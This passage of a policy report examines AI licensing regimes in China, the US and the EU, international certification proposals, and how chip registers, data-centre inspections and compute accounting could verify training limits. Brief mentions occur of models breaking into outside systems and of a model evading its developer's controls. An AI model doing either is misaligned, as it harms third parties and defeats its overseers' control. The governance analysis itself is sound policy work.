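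China's rule is the closest to a real licence. Before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The regulations call this a filing, but officials test the models and can withhold registration. They had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, so an AI industry can be large and fast-moving even when companies need permission before release. China's experience is less informative about dangerous abilities, because the tests mostly cover content, including political content. It is no guide to licensing training, because the rule exempts models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public.

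The United States has no federal law requiring permission, but federal officials have restricted models anyway. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary review of models before release, 17 months after revoking his predecessor's AI order (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*). On 12 June, according to CSIS, the government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Mythos could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. In August, ARI (2026) wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI campaigns for a federal law, so it has a reason to describe the present system harshly. If ARI is right, American developers already face a kind of licensing without published criteria.

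Two bills in Congress would have replaced this discretion with a procedure. Senator Mark Warner's bill would have created an AI Safety Board and required access to a model 45 days before its release. Opponents blocked it on 29 September 2026.

The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July, assigns duties by developer size. All frontier developers would publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents. According to Policy Gradients, large developers would also need a third party to certify that they follow their chosen safety framework, and only the very largest would need a licensed evaluator to judge whether their precautions are good enough. A new under secretary of commerce would license the evaluators. Trahan's office (2026) says the main rules would have 180-day deadlines.

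According to BillTrack50, the bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development as well as its deployment if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. No other American proposal in the table would let an official halt a training run. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

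Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, is narrower. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a model could be blocked if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

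An Anthropic spokesperson said the company's draft bill represents its June framework, but the two differ in important ways. In June, Anthropic suggested licensing evaluators and rating them. Under the draft, evaluators would only register with the Commerce Department, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that they could certify themselves. The lawyer Charlie Bullock expects such auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. In the June framework, going to court was one of several options for restraining the agency, and an evaluator's findings could be grounds for action. Under the draft, the department would have to ask a federal court for an order and make its own case, separate from the evaluator's. The judge would owe no deference to either, and would have to consider the harm the order would do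 to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model alone.

There is a case for strict limits on this power. Amodei had asked for protection against political favouritism, and the directive of 12 June showed how abruptly officials could act against one company. But requiring the risk to be imminent seems a mistake. An evaluator can find that a model would help someone make a weapon, but can rarely say that an attack is about to happen. By the time an attack is imminent, the model may have been public for months. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*), but its head of federal affairs conceded only that the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough".

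### The White House accord

On the day opponents blocked Warner's bill, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's new name for AI. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord followed several incidents in which companies' models had broken into outside systems, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of checks:

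1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers and unintended hacking.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

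Under this arrangement, the auditor's report goes no further than the company's own directors. The accord sets no penalty and names nobody to enforce it, so a company could release a model after a damning audit without breaking any law. Trump called the document "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but did not say who would sit on it. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they acknowledged in the text that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. If companies do hire outside auditors, a later licensing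 office will have experienced people to call on.

### Whether licences protect the largest firms

Critics have long suspected that licensing favors the leading companies. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and evaluators over far more revenue than a small rival can, and it has more say over the rules. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation.

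Data protection law provides some evidence for this suspicion. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites before and after the EU began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation in May 2018. Within a week, the sites' use of outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, had fallen by 15% for European visitors. The sites tended to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Most of the change had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

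The data protection rules applied to small firms as well as large ones, while the AI proposals mostly exempt small developers. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office defends the FRONTIER Act this way, saying that coverage depends on substantial investment in AI research. This is a fair answer to concerns about cost, since a company that spends $1 billion a year on research can afford an evaluator. It is a weaker answer to the fear that officials will favour companies they know, because a challenger would come under the rules just as it became a serious competitor. A slow or hostile decision then could greatly benefit its rivals.

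Large developers seem to shape rules to fit their existing practice more than they seek strict rules to keep others out. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals failed, while milder ones that resembled what companies already did became law. One would expect the leaders to lobby for strict licensing if it reliably protected them. Sam Altman did ask for licensing in 2023, but Anthropic's draft would make models harder to block. If licensing did concentrate the industry somewhat, a training limit would be easier to enforce because there would be fewer companies to inspect.

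### Whether licences drive the work abroad

Sceptics start from the premise that limiting only some developers moves the work elsewhere. The strength of this premise depends on whether the licence covers release or training.

A developer cannot escape a release licence by moving abroad, because whether the licence applies depends on where the customers are. The EU's AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, including one that trained it in Texas or Shenzhen. Some companies have responded by withholding products. In July 2024, for example, Meta said it would withhold from the EU its next models that handle both images and text, citing unpredictable regulation there. When a company does this, European users lose access to the product and the developer loses them as customers for it.

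This protection is weaker for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A government can forbid companies on its territory to host an unlicensed foreign model, but it can do much less about copies on private computers, and there may be no seller it can fine.

A training licence is easier to avoid, because a developer could train the model in a country without licensing and then bring it home. No country has yet required a licence to train, so nobody has observed how many developers would do this. California's law is too new and too mild to be a test.

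Shipping shows that flight to more lenient countries can happen on a large scale. Shipowners can register a vessel in a country they have little connection with, and many choose one with low fees and taxes. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's merchant tonnage. Governments responded by checking ships at the ports where they do business. European port authorities have inspected foreign ships under common rules since 1982, and they can detain a dangerous ship wherever it is registered. The AI equivalent would be to require evidence of licensed training before a model could go on sale.

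### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a way to spread licensing across countries without a world regulator. States would agree on minimum standards and create an International AI Organization to check whether each country's laws and regulators met them. The organisation would certify countries, and each country would still license its own companies. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export advanced chips to them. The ozone and chemical weapons treaties also restrict trade with non-members.

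The proposal makes enforcing the trade rules a condition of certification, to stop members from leaving enforcement to one another. Suppose countries A, B and C are certified and D is not. B would like to keep buying D's cheap AI services while A and C bear the cost of refusing them. But if B buys from D, it loses its own certificate, and A and C must then refuse B's goods too. B can safely ignore the rules only if most of the others do so at the same time.

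This works only when a country would gain more from access to the certified market than from staying outside it. A few small economies could not put much pressure on the United States or China. Trager and colleagues accept that the system may have to begin with a few countries and expand.

Civil aviation works in a similar way. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, each country certifies its own aircraft and pilots, and other members recognise those certificates if the standards behind them meet an agreed minimum. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits governments but cannot ground an airline. Countries with valuable markets apply the pressure to comply. In May 2021 the FAA judged that Mexico's aviation authority fell short of international standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones. Mexico changed its aviation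 law in response and regained the top rating in September 2023, more than two years later.

In banking, the Financial Action Task Force, which rich countries founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering without a treaty. It publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere treat customers from those countries with more suspicion. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that being on the list reduces the money flowing into a country by 7.6% of its GDP on average. Governments have responded by passing laws. The task force reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactorily adopted its recommendations, up from 36% ten years earlier, but that many still did little to catch or punish launderers. An AI certificate could have the same weakness if a country passes an exemplary licensing law but its licensing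 office employs nobody who can test an AI model.

AI is also harder to stop at a border than an airliner or a payment. An airliner has a registration number painted on its side, and most international payments pass through a few large banks, but software written with an unlicensed model looks like any other software. The import rule would be practical for AI services sold openly under a company's name, and much less so for ordinary goods that AI helped to design.

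Trager and colleagues leave out AI that governments build for their armies and intelligence services, because they expect arms control to be slower. This makes the scheme easier to join but limits what it can do, since a state could obey every civilian rule and still train its most dangerous model in a military data centre.

Amodei proposes a coalition that would use similar tools to help democracies outcompete governments that use AI for repression. Its members would share chips and coordinate safety rules while denying chips to adversaries, and the advantages of membership would gradually attract other countries. Any country could qualify under Trager's plan by regulating AI well, but Amodei's coalition would also require members to reject AI-powered repression. It might spread licensing quickly among allies, but it would give China little reason to accept a limit on training.

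### National law under the chemical weapons treaty

The CWC also relies on its members to regulate private companies and laboratories. Each member must make it a crime for anyone on its territory to do what the treaty forbids, and must set up a national authority to deal with the OPCW and other members. The treaty also contains a small licensing system. A laboratory that makes more than 100 grams a year of the most dangerous listed chemicals, for purposes such as medical research, needs its government's approval. Britain goes further and requires anyone who makes or uses those chemicals to have a licence, with exceptions for very small amounts.

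Members of the chemical weapons treaty must apply their laws to their own citizens wherever they are. A chemist who moves to a country outside the treaty to make nerve gas still breaks the law of their home country. A similar clause in an AI agreement would make it an offence for a member's citizens to work for an unlicensed foreign laboratory. This would partly answer Nora Belrose's prediction that researchers would join foreign laboratories, perhaps remotely. It would not stop people who were willing to change citizenship or never return.

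Many members were slow to pass the national laws needed to carry out the treaty. By 2003, six years after it took effect, so many lacked adequate laws that the OPCW adopted an action plan to help them. In the late 2010s, only about 120 of the 193 members had laws covering all the measures the OPCW considered essential. Members faced no automatic loss of trade for being late, unlike countries that fail an aviation or banking review. The delay mattered less than it might have, because many of the late countries had little chemical industry. Similar gaps in national laws could be tolerable under an AI agreement at first, while few countries can train frontier models, but members would need to close them before large data centres spread to the countries without laws.

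## How compliance would be checked: chemical plants and data centres

A state that accepts a training limit gives something up, so it will want a way to check that its rivals are giving up the same, which arms controllers call verification. Since 1997, inspectors under the CWC have monitored both weapons stocks, which states had to destroy, and the ordinary chemical industry, which had to keep operating. Data centres, like chemical plants, serve ordinary industrial purposes, but inspectors might have to watch them as closely as weapons stores.

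### Declaring and destroying the weapons

Each state that joins the CWC has 30 days to declare its chemical weapons, the places where it keeps them and the factories that made them. It also declares civilian plants that handle more than set quantities of listed chemicals, and updates that declaration every year. Inspectors then make a baseline visit to each weapons site. They count shells and containers, compare the count with the declaration and attach seals so that a later team can tell whether anything has moved.

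Inspectors watch most closely while chemical weapons are being destroyed. They stay at a destruction plant for as long as it is working, observing in person and with cameras and other instruments. According to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, eight states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, including 70,493 tonnes in the most dangerous category. The United States destroyed the last of these agents in July 2023. The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) lists 97 declared production sites in 14 states. Governments destroyed 74 of these and converted 23 to peaceful uses.

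The treaty gave states ten years to destroy their chemical weapons. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a state should test its first destruction plant for the most dangerous chemicals in the second year and destroy at least 1% of its stock of them by the third. The United States took 26 years to finish. The delay probably did little harm, because inspectors knew where the remaining weapons were and could check that they stayed there.

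All these figures are for declared weapons. Inspectors can confirm that a state has destroyed everything it declared, but confirming that the declaration is complete is much harder, and the OPCW never managed to do so for Syria.

### Sampling the chemical industry

Civilian plants get shorter and less frequent visits. In 2025 the OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 states, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). They covered 11 sites in Schedule 1, the most dangerous category, 49 in Schedule 2 and 10 in Schedule 3. The other 130 were plants that make unlisted chemicals.

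A Schedule 2 plant gets 48 hours' notice of an inspection that can last 96 hours. For Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals, the notice is 120 hours and the inspection lasts 24 hours, according to the US regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile. When the inspection team lands, officials check its equipment against an approved list and must get the team to the plant within 12 hours, according to the American Chemical Society. The inspectors tour the plant, compare its records with the declaration and look for signs that it has made a Schedule 1 chemical.

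The OPCW rarely inspects most chemical plants. By 2013, 80 states had declared 5,382 industrial sites. At 200 inspections a year, the OPCW would need 27 years to visit that many sites once. It inspects riskier sites more often, but it cannot concentrate on a single country because no state has to accept more than 20 inspections a year for Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals combined, however many plants it has.

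This sampling is cheap. The OPCW (2025) budgeted €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification. It employs about 500 people. It still has trouble doing its job. When members approved the budget, 32 were behind with their payments. The OPCW planned 210 industry inspections for 2026, fewer than the 241 a year that the Indian delegation described in *Agenda Item 13* (2025) as the practice before the pandemic. In March 2026 the director-general warned that travel costs and worsening security might prevent the OPCW from completing even those 210.

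### The inspection nobody has requested

A member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection of any site in that country, declared or not. The suspected state has no right to refuse. Only the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection, by a three-quarters vote of its 41 members within 12 hours of receiving the request. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* reproduces the treaty's rules for what happens after a request.

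| Hours from the inspectors' arrival in the country | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least 12 before | The OPCW tells the suspected state which site it will inspect |
| By 12 after | The state starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| By 24 after | If the state objects to the boundary in the request, it proposes another |
| By 36 after | Inspectors reach the edge of the site |
| By 108 after | Inspectors go inside |
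| Up to 84 more | Inspectors work on the site, then leave |

With the minimum notice, inspectors are inside within 120 hours of the first warning. The state that asked for the inspection may send an observer, but the host decides what the observer can see, according to a guide for American companies from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2006).

The rules of managed access apply inside the site. The host may put away papers that have nothing to do with the treaty, cover equipment and insist that inspectors test samples only for relevant chemicals. It must then offer another way to answer the inspectors' question. For example, if it will not open a whole building, it can let them choose a few rooms at random.

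As of October 2025, no member of the OPCW had ever requested a challenge inspection, although the organisation had held practice runs. Its staff cannot start one themselves. The United States has accused several members of breaking the treaty but has not requested an inspection of any of them. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested one in April 2018 instead of bombing Syria. But a request can reveal what a government's spies know, and an inspection that finds nothing would embarrass the government that asked for it.

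The timetable would be fast enough for AI. Even on 100,000 H100s, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about a month, so inspectors who got inside on the fifth day could still stop it. But a procedure that no member used in 28 years cannot be the main safeguard. Routine visits like those at chemical plants would be too infrequent, because a developer could start and finish a run between two of them, and the trained model is a file that is easy to copy. It would be better to monitor the largest data centres like chemical weapons destruction plants, where inspectors stay on site.

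### Counting the chips

An AI treaty's equivalent of the declaration would be a register of chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (November 2024), MIRI researchers Scher and Thiergart recommended tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres, because very few companies can make advanced chips. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

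Inspectors at the factory would record each chip's serial number and its buyer. Owners would then report every sale, move and disposal. Inspectors have monitored a factory's output before. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors kept watch outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and checked vehicles large enough to carry a missile. Chips are much smaller than missiles, so inspectors would also need to see the factory's records and packing lines. China also makes some AI chips, and its factories would need the same inspections.

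No international register of AI chips exists. Manufacturers know who first buys their chips, and the United States requires licences to export the most advanced ones to some countries, but smuggling continues. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with 140,000 as their middle estimate.

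The register would have to be very accurate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If the register missed half a percent of them, those chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a month. To enforce the ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty, inspectors would have to notice if even 1,000 chips, or one in 20,000, were missing.

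Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to handle about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, so a 1% measurement error would hide enough for ten bombs. Chips are easier to account for in one respect, because an inspector can count them and read their serial numbers, whereas plutonium in a processing plant is dissolved in liquid and sticks to pipes.

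A chip register would be weakest at covering chips already in use. Their owners would have to declare them, as CWC members declared their weapons, and inspectors would have to look for any they left out. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling every year, chips sold before the register began would provide only a ninth of the total after two years. But the number of old chips would not fall until they broke or became too expensive to run, and a few thousand would be enough to break a low training limit.

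### Finding the data centres

Governments can look for large data centres without anyone's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by whose cooperation they require. Five need none from the suspected state: satellite images, reports from insiders, electricity monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence. All five already exist. For instance, the IAEA uses satellite images to check what governments tell it about nuclear sites and to plan inspections.

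Large sites stand out because of their electricity use. OpenAI ended 2025 with 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 110 megawatts, as much as some 90,000 American homes, and would need cooling equipment and power lines sized for that load. A site with 1,000 would draw about a megawatt, as many ordinary buildings do. Wasil and colleagues accept that coarse measurements of electricity may reveal only large violations.

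Christina Krawec (2026) suggests adding a public database to these methods. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* reviews 24 tools that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to judge whether a country's nuclear programme is peaceful, and looks for an AI equivalent of each. One is a database that collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day and labels them by country and site. Analysts check the labels and compare the material with governments' declarations. Krawec rates an AI version as highly feasible because independent researchers could build it without permission from any government or company. It would be incomplete, but it could show a treaty's inspectors where to look first.

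The number of sites inspectors would have to watch depends on the limit and on how widely companies have spread the chips. Epoch AI estimates that chips equal to about 16 million H100s were operating at the end of 2025. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power and Meta about a tenth, though both used much of it for purposes other than frontier models. Anthropic probably had access to more than 1 million H100-equivalents, and xAI to 600,000 to 700,000. The frontier laboratories of these four companies and OpenAI together probably used less than half of the world total. Inspectors who watched only those laboratories would therefore probably miss most of the computing power that could train a model.

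Some of this computing power is in very few places. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 500,000 H100-equivalents at an Amazon site in Indiana, and xAI had about 550,000 at two sites in Memphis. Together, the three sites held about a fifteenth of the world's operating AI compute. If every data centre had 100,000 H100-equivalents, there would be 160 to watch, fewer than the number of chemical sites the OPCW inspects in a year, but there would be 16,000 if each had 1,000. The true distribution is somewhere between these extremes, so the inspectors' work would grow quickly as the limit was lowered.

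Developers can also disperse a training run among several sites, which weakens detection and may oblige inspectors to cover fairly small data centres.

Cloud companies, which rent out computers, could do some of the checking. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a plan in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before a large training run, and the cloud company would confirm the notice before providing the chips. The board considers this technically feasible. The plan would work better for OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their computing power, than for Google and Meta, which own most of theirs. A government using its own data centre for secret work would have no outside supplier to check on it.

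### Inspecting a data centre

Once inspectors know where a data centre is, they can count its chips, check the serial numbers against the register, look for signs of tampering and install cameras to make sure no chips leave. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start doing this immediately, since it takes no new technology. The inspectors would, however, need permission to enter. MIRI's *Summary* of their report, from March 2026, suggests an arrangement like that of the START nuclear treaties, under which American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile bases at short notice.

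Krawec is less hopeful about an official list of hardware, rating its feasibility as low. Nuclear sites must give the IAEA an itemised list of their nuclear material, and an AI version would list every chip, server and cooling system in a data centre. Scher and Thiergart ask whether inspectors would know how to count chips. Krawec also asks who would have the authority to demand the list, and nobody has that authority at present. The states that signed the CWC faced the same gap in 1993, and spent four years setting up the OPCW and training its inspectors before the treaty took effect.

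An AI inspectorate would need people who understand chips and large computer networks, and most of them work for the companies it would inspect or for their suppliers. Governments would also care who the inspectors were. Under the CWC, the OPCW sends each member the names, nationalities and ranks of its proposed inspectors (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *General Rules of Verification*), and a member can reject individuals in advance. The United States and China would surely want the same right over AI inspectors.

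Chips that report their own location could reduce the number of visits. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply signed with a secret digital key. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a thousandth of a second. If the round trip takes four thousandths of a second or less, the chip must be within 600 km of the server. A slow reply doesn't establish how far away the chip is, since the network may just be busy, so the method needs servers in many countries.

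Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software, optional for its customers, that could show which country its chips were in. The weakness for a treaty between rivals is the cryptographic key inside the chip, because anyone who extracted it could report false locations. Scher and Thiergart doubt that present chips could withstand a government with time and money. Better protection has to come from the chip designers, or from a separate secure processor next to the chip.

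### Checking what the chips are doing

The hardest part of the scheme is telling whether the declared chips in a data centre are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. This problem has no close equivalent in the CWC. A chemical plant that makes a nerve agent leaves traces that a laboratory can find in a sample. Inspectors at a data centre must either watch the work or reconstruct it from records, because computing leaves no such residue.

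One approach, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, resembles a financial audit. The operator logs everything its chips do, and inspectors check that the log is accurate, then work out whether the unexplained time would be enough for a violation.

Suppose a data centre has 20,000 H100s. In a 30-day month, they provide 20,000 × 720 = 14.4 million chip-hours. At 40% of its peak speed, a chip performs about 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the site can perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in the month. If the limit is 10^26 operations, the site would need about five months to reach it, even if inspectors knew nothing about its work. If the limit is 10^24, 5% of one month's chip-hours would be enough to reach it. Inspectors would then have to account for more than 95% of the site's activity every month and keep a running total of the rest.

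To check the log, inspectors can rerun the work in randomly chosen entries and see whether the results match. If 5% of the entries are false, the chance that a random sample of 60 misses all of them is 0.95^60, or less than 5%. If only 1% are false, inspectors need a sample of about 300 to be as sure. The sample size needed depends on the share of false entries and hardly at all on the size of the data centre, which makes this method promising for very large sites.

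However, computers doing AI work do not always produce the same numbers when they repeat a calculation, so inspectors need to know how much the numbers can differ without cheating. They also need somewhere to do the checking. The log may contain a company's most valuable methods or a government's secrets, and neither side would accept checks run on the other's computers. The usual proposal is a small data centre that both sides build, inspect and guard together. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order", and no such data centre exists.

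Another approach is to limit what the chips can do. In training, large groups of chips constantly exchange large amounts of data. Answering a customer in text requires far less traffic in and out. Scher and Thiergart propose grouping chips, perhaps 128 at a time, with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to everything else. The group could then serve customers but would be of little use for a large training run. They think this would take only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see any code. The arrangement would be awkward for companies that use the same chips for training and for customers at different times of day, because inspectors would have to approve every change to the wiring.

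The method works better for pretraining than for reinforcement learning, because a model practising tasks can look from the outside like one in ordinary use. Scher and Thiergart focus on pretraining and accept that future agreements may have to cover later stages of training.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, fit these methods into a larger scheme. They drew on interviews with 18 experts and consider only rules for activities that use thousands of chips for several months. Inspectors would need to check whether the declared work happened as the developer described it, whether the models, data and code meet the rules, whether the operator has accounted for all the work in its known data centres, and whether it has any secret ones. The paper describes six "layers" of verification, each of which could eventually answer all four questions.

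| Layer | What it would observe | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chips | A record that each chip keeps of its own work | Unsolved technical problems; owners might have to replace less secure chips |
| Devices on the network | Data passing between chips | Some versions could fit existing chips; the strongest need new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether physical activity matches the declared work | Could fit existing chips; needs trusted computers for the analysis |
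| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know | Could start now; success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between people's accounts | Could start now; some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Whatever spies and intercepted messages reveal | In use already; other countries cannot easily confirm the findings |

Several imperfect layers of verification can be strong together. If each of three layers had a 50% chance of catching a violation, and their failures were independent, all three would miss it only one time in eight. Baker and colleagues describe their layers as largely independent. That seems right for a power meter and a whistleblower, but less so for whistleblowers and interviews, since a government that frightened its engineers into silence would weaken both.

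Insiders have exposed secret weapons work before. The chemist Vil Mirzayanov revealed the Novichok programme in the Russian press in 1992, and the authorities arrested him. Rewards might encourage more people to come forward. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties their information brings in. Three people shared $83 million, a fifth of a $415 million settlement, after reporting that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. An engineer in an authoritarian state would need a safe way out of the country as well as the money.

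If an agreement also required tests of what models can do, inspectors would need to be sure they had the real model, as they would when measuring perplexity. Nvidia's newer chips offer confidential computing, which keeps data hidden while the chip processes it, even from the computer's owner. A developer could supply the model, an inspector could supply the questions, and both would see only the result of a program they had approved together. The software could also confirm that the model was identical to the one in public use. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks confidential computing can already support some checks, but probably can't protect them against everything a government could try. MIRI adds in its summary that even a secure test has limited value for now, because AI abilities are growing faster than evaluators' skill at measuring them.

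### How long it would take, and where the reports disagree

Estimates of how long it would take to develop monitoring hardware, and at what cost, vary widely. Scher and Thiergart think that engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that experts' estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". The lowest cost estimate is about what the OPCW spends on verification in a year or two, and a tiny fraction of the roughly $1 trillion a year that Epoch AI expects companies to be investing in AI chips and data centres in 2026. Money is therefore unlikely to be the obstacle, but it is much less certain whether the devices would resist a determined government.

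In *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues rated several kinds of agreement by whether states could verify them immediately and whether they could after five years of serious effort. They judged that states could already verify a joint project to which each contributed chips or money. States could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years' work, using monitoring devices in the data centres and a jointly checked site for the analysis. Detailed rules for AI in weapons would still be difficult to verify even then.

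This seems to contradict Scher and Thiergart, who consider many agreements feasible to verify even if governments need them very soon. But the two reports make different assumptions. Scher and Thiergart assume that national leaders badly want the agreement and will let inspectors in, and they argue that physical access can often replace technology that is not ready. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use the same kinds of computers for secret work, that AI methods will improve fast, and that small data centres will matter. They look for checks that those armies and agencies could tolerate. Both conclusions can be true, because inspectors could check a training limit soon if governments opened their data centres, and in about five years if governments insisted on more secrecy.

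Baker and colleagues take a position between the two. They found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, and they think interviews and whistleblowers could provide some assurance with little preparation. But they expect a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They want governments to pay for the research, run pilot schemes with willing companies and hire people to attack the devices before any treaty depends on them.

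The agreement among these reports is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same small group of specialists worked on several of them. Miles Brundage co-wrote both Baker's report and Harack's, Scher contributed to Harack's, and all three lead authors advised on the UN brief. Their proposals also lack a record like the OPCW's, which has carried out more than 8,000 inspections. In March 2026, MIRI still described secure chips and trusted computing sites as subjects for research.

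The history of arms control gives some reason to do that research before a treaty is agreed. Harack and colleagues note that late in the Cold War, new ways of checking missiles widened the range of agreements that Washington and Moscow could consider. Governments that pay for monitoring devices now could later sign a limit that requires fewer inspectors. If they wait for a crisis, they may still be able to agree on a limit, but they would probably have to let a rival's inspectors work inside their most important data centres.

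## How much surveillance this takes, and what it exposes

The amount of surveillance a government would need to enforce a training limit depends on how low the limit is and how long it has to last. It could range from putting cameras in a few hundred data centres to reading researchers' email. Supporters of limits usually have something like the cameras in mind, while critics are usually thinking of something like reading email.

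### From data centres to researchers

Under the lightest arrangement, inspectors watch only the largest data centres, and nearly everyone they affect works for a few companies. A heavier arrangement also registers small clusters of connected chips and the customers who rent chips from cloud companies. Banks already identify their customers, and in January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers. A full register would also cover universities, hospitals and start-ups. The heaviest arrangement restricts research. Officials decide which training methods people may study or publish, and they keep track of the people who know how to improve those methods.

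| Power | Limit that needs it | What officials would have to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Watching large data centres | 10^26 FLOP | 160 sites with 100,000 H100s each |
| Registering smaller clusters and cloud customers | 10^24 FLOP | 16,000 sites with 1,000 H100s each |
| Registering single server rooms as well | 10^22 FLOP | 1 million clusters of 16 H100s |
| Restricting research | Any limit meant to hold AI's abilities down for many years | Scientists and what they publish |

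Like the earlier count of data centres, these figures assume that all clusters are the same size. In this case, each is just large enough to reach the limit in about a month. A smaller cluster could also reach the limit by running for longer. A site with 10,000 H100s would take about ten months to reach 10^26 FLOP, so cautious inspectors would watch more than 160 sites.

MIRI's draft treaty would use all these powers. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about half a million dollars, would have to be in a monitored facility. The draft also forbids research into more efficient training methods.

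The surveillance needed also grows over time, because a compute cap has to fall as algorithms improve. Inspectors could enforce a six-month pause by monitoring only large data centres. But if algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold each year, a cap that began at 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to about 10^22 within five years, and governments would have to register a million server rooms. To avoid lowering the cap, they would have to stop people from discovering better training methods.

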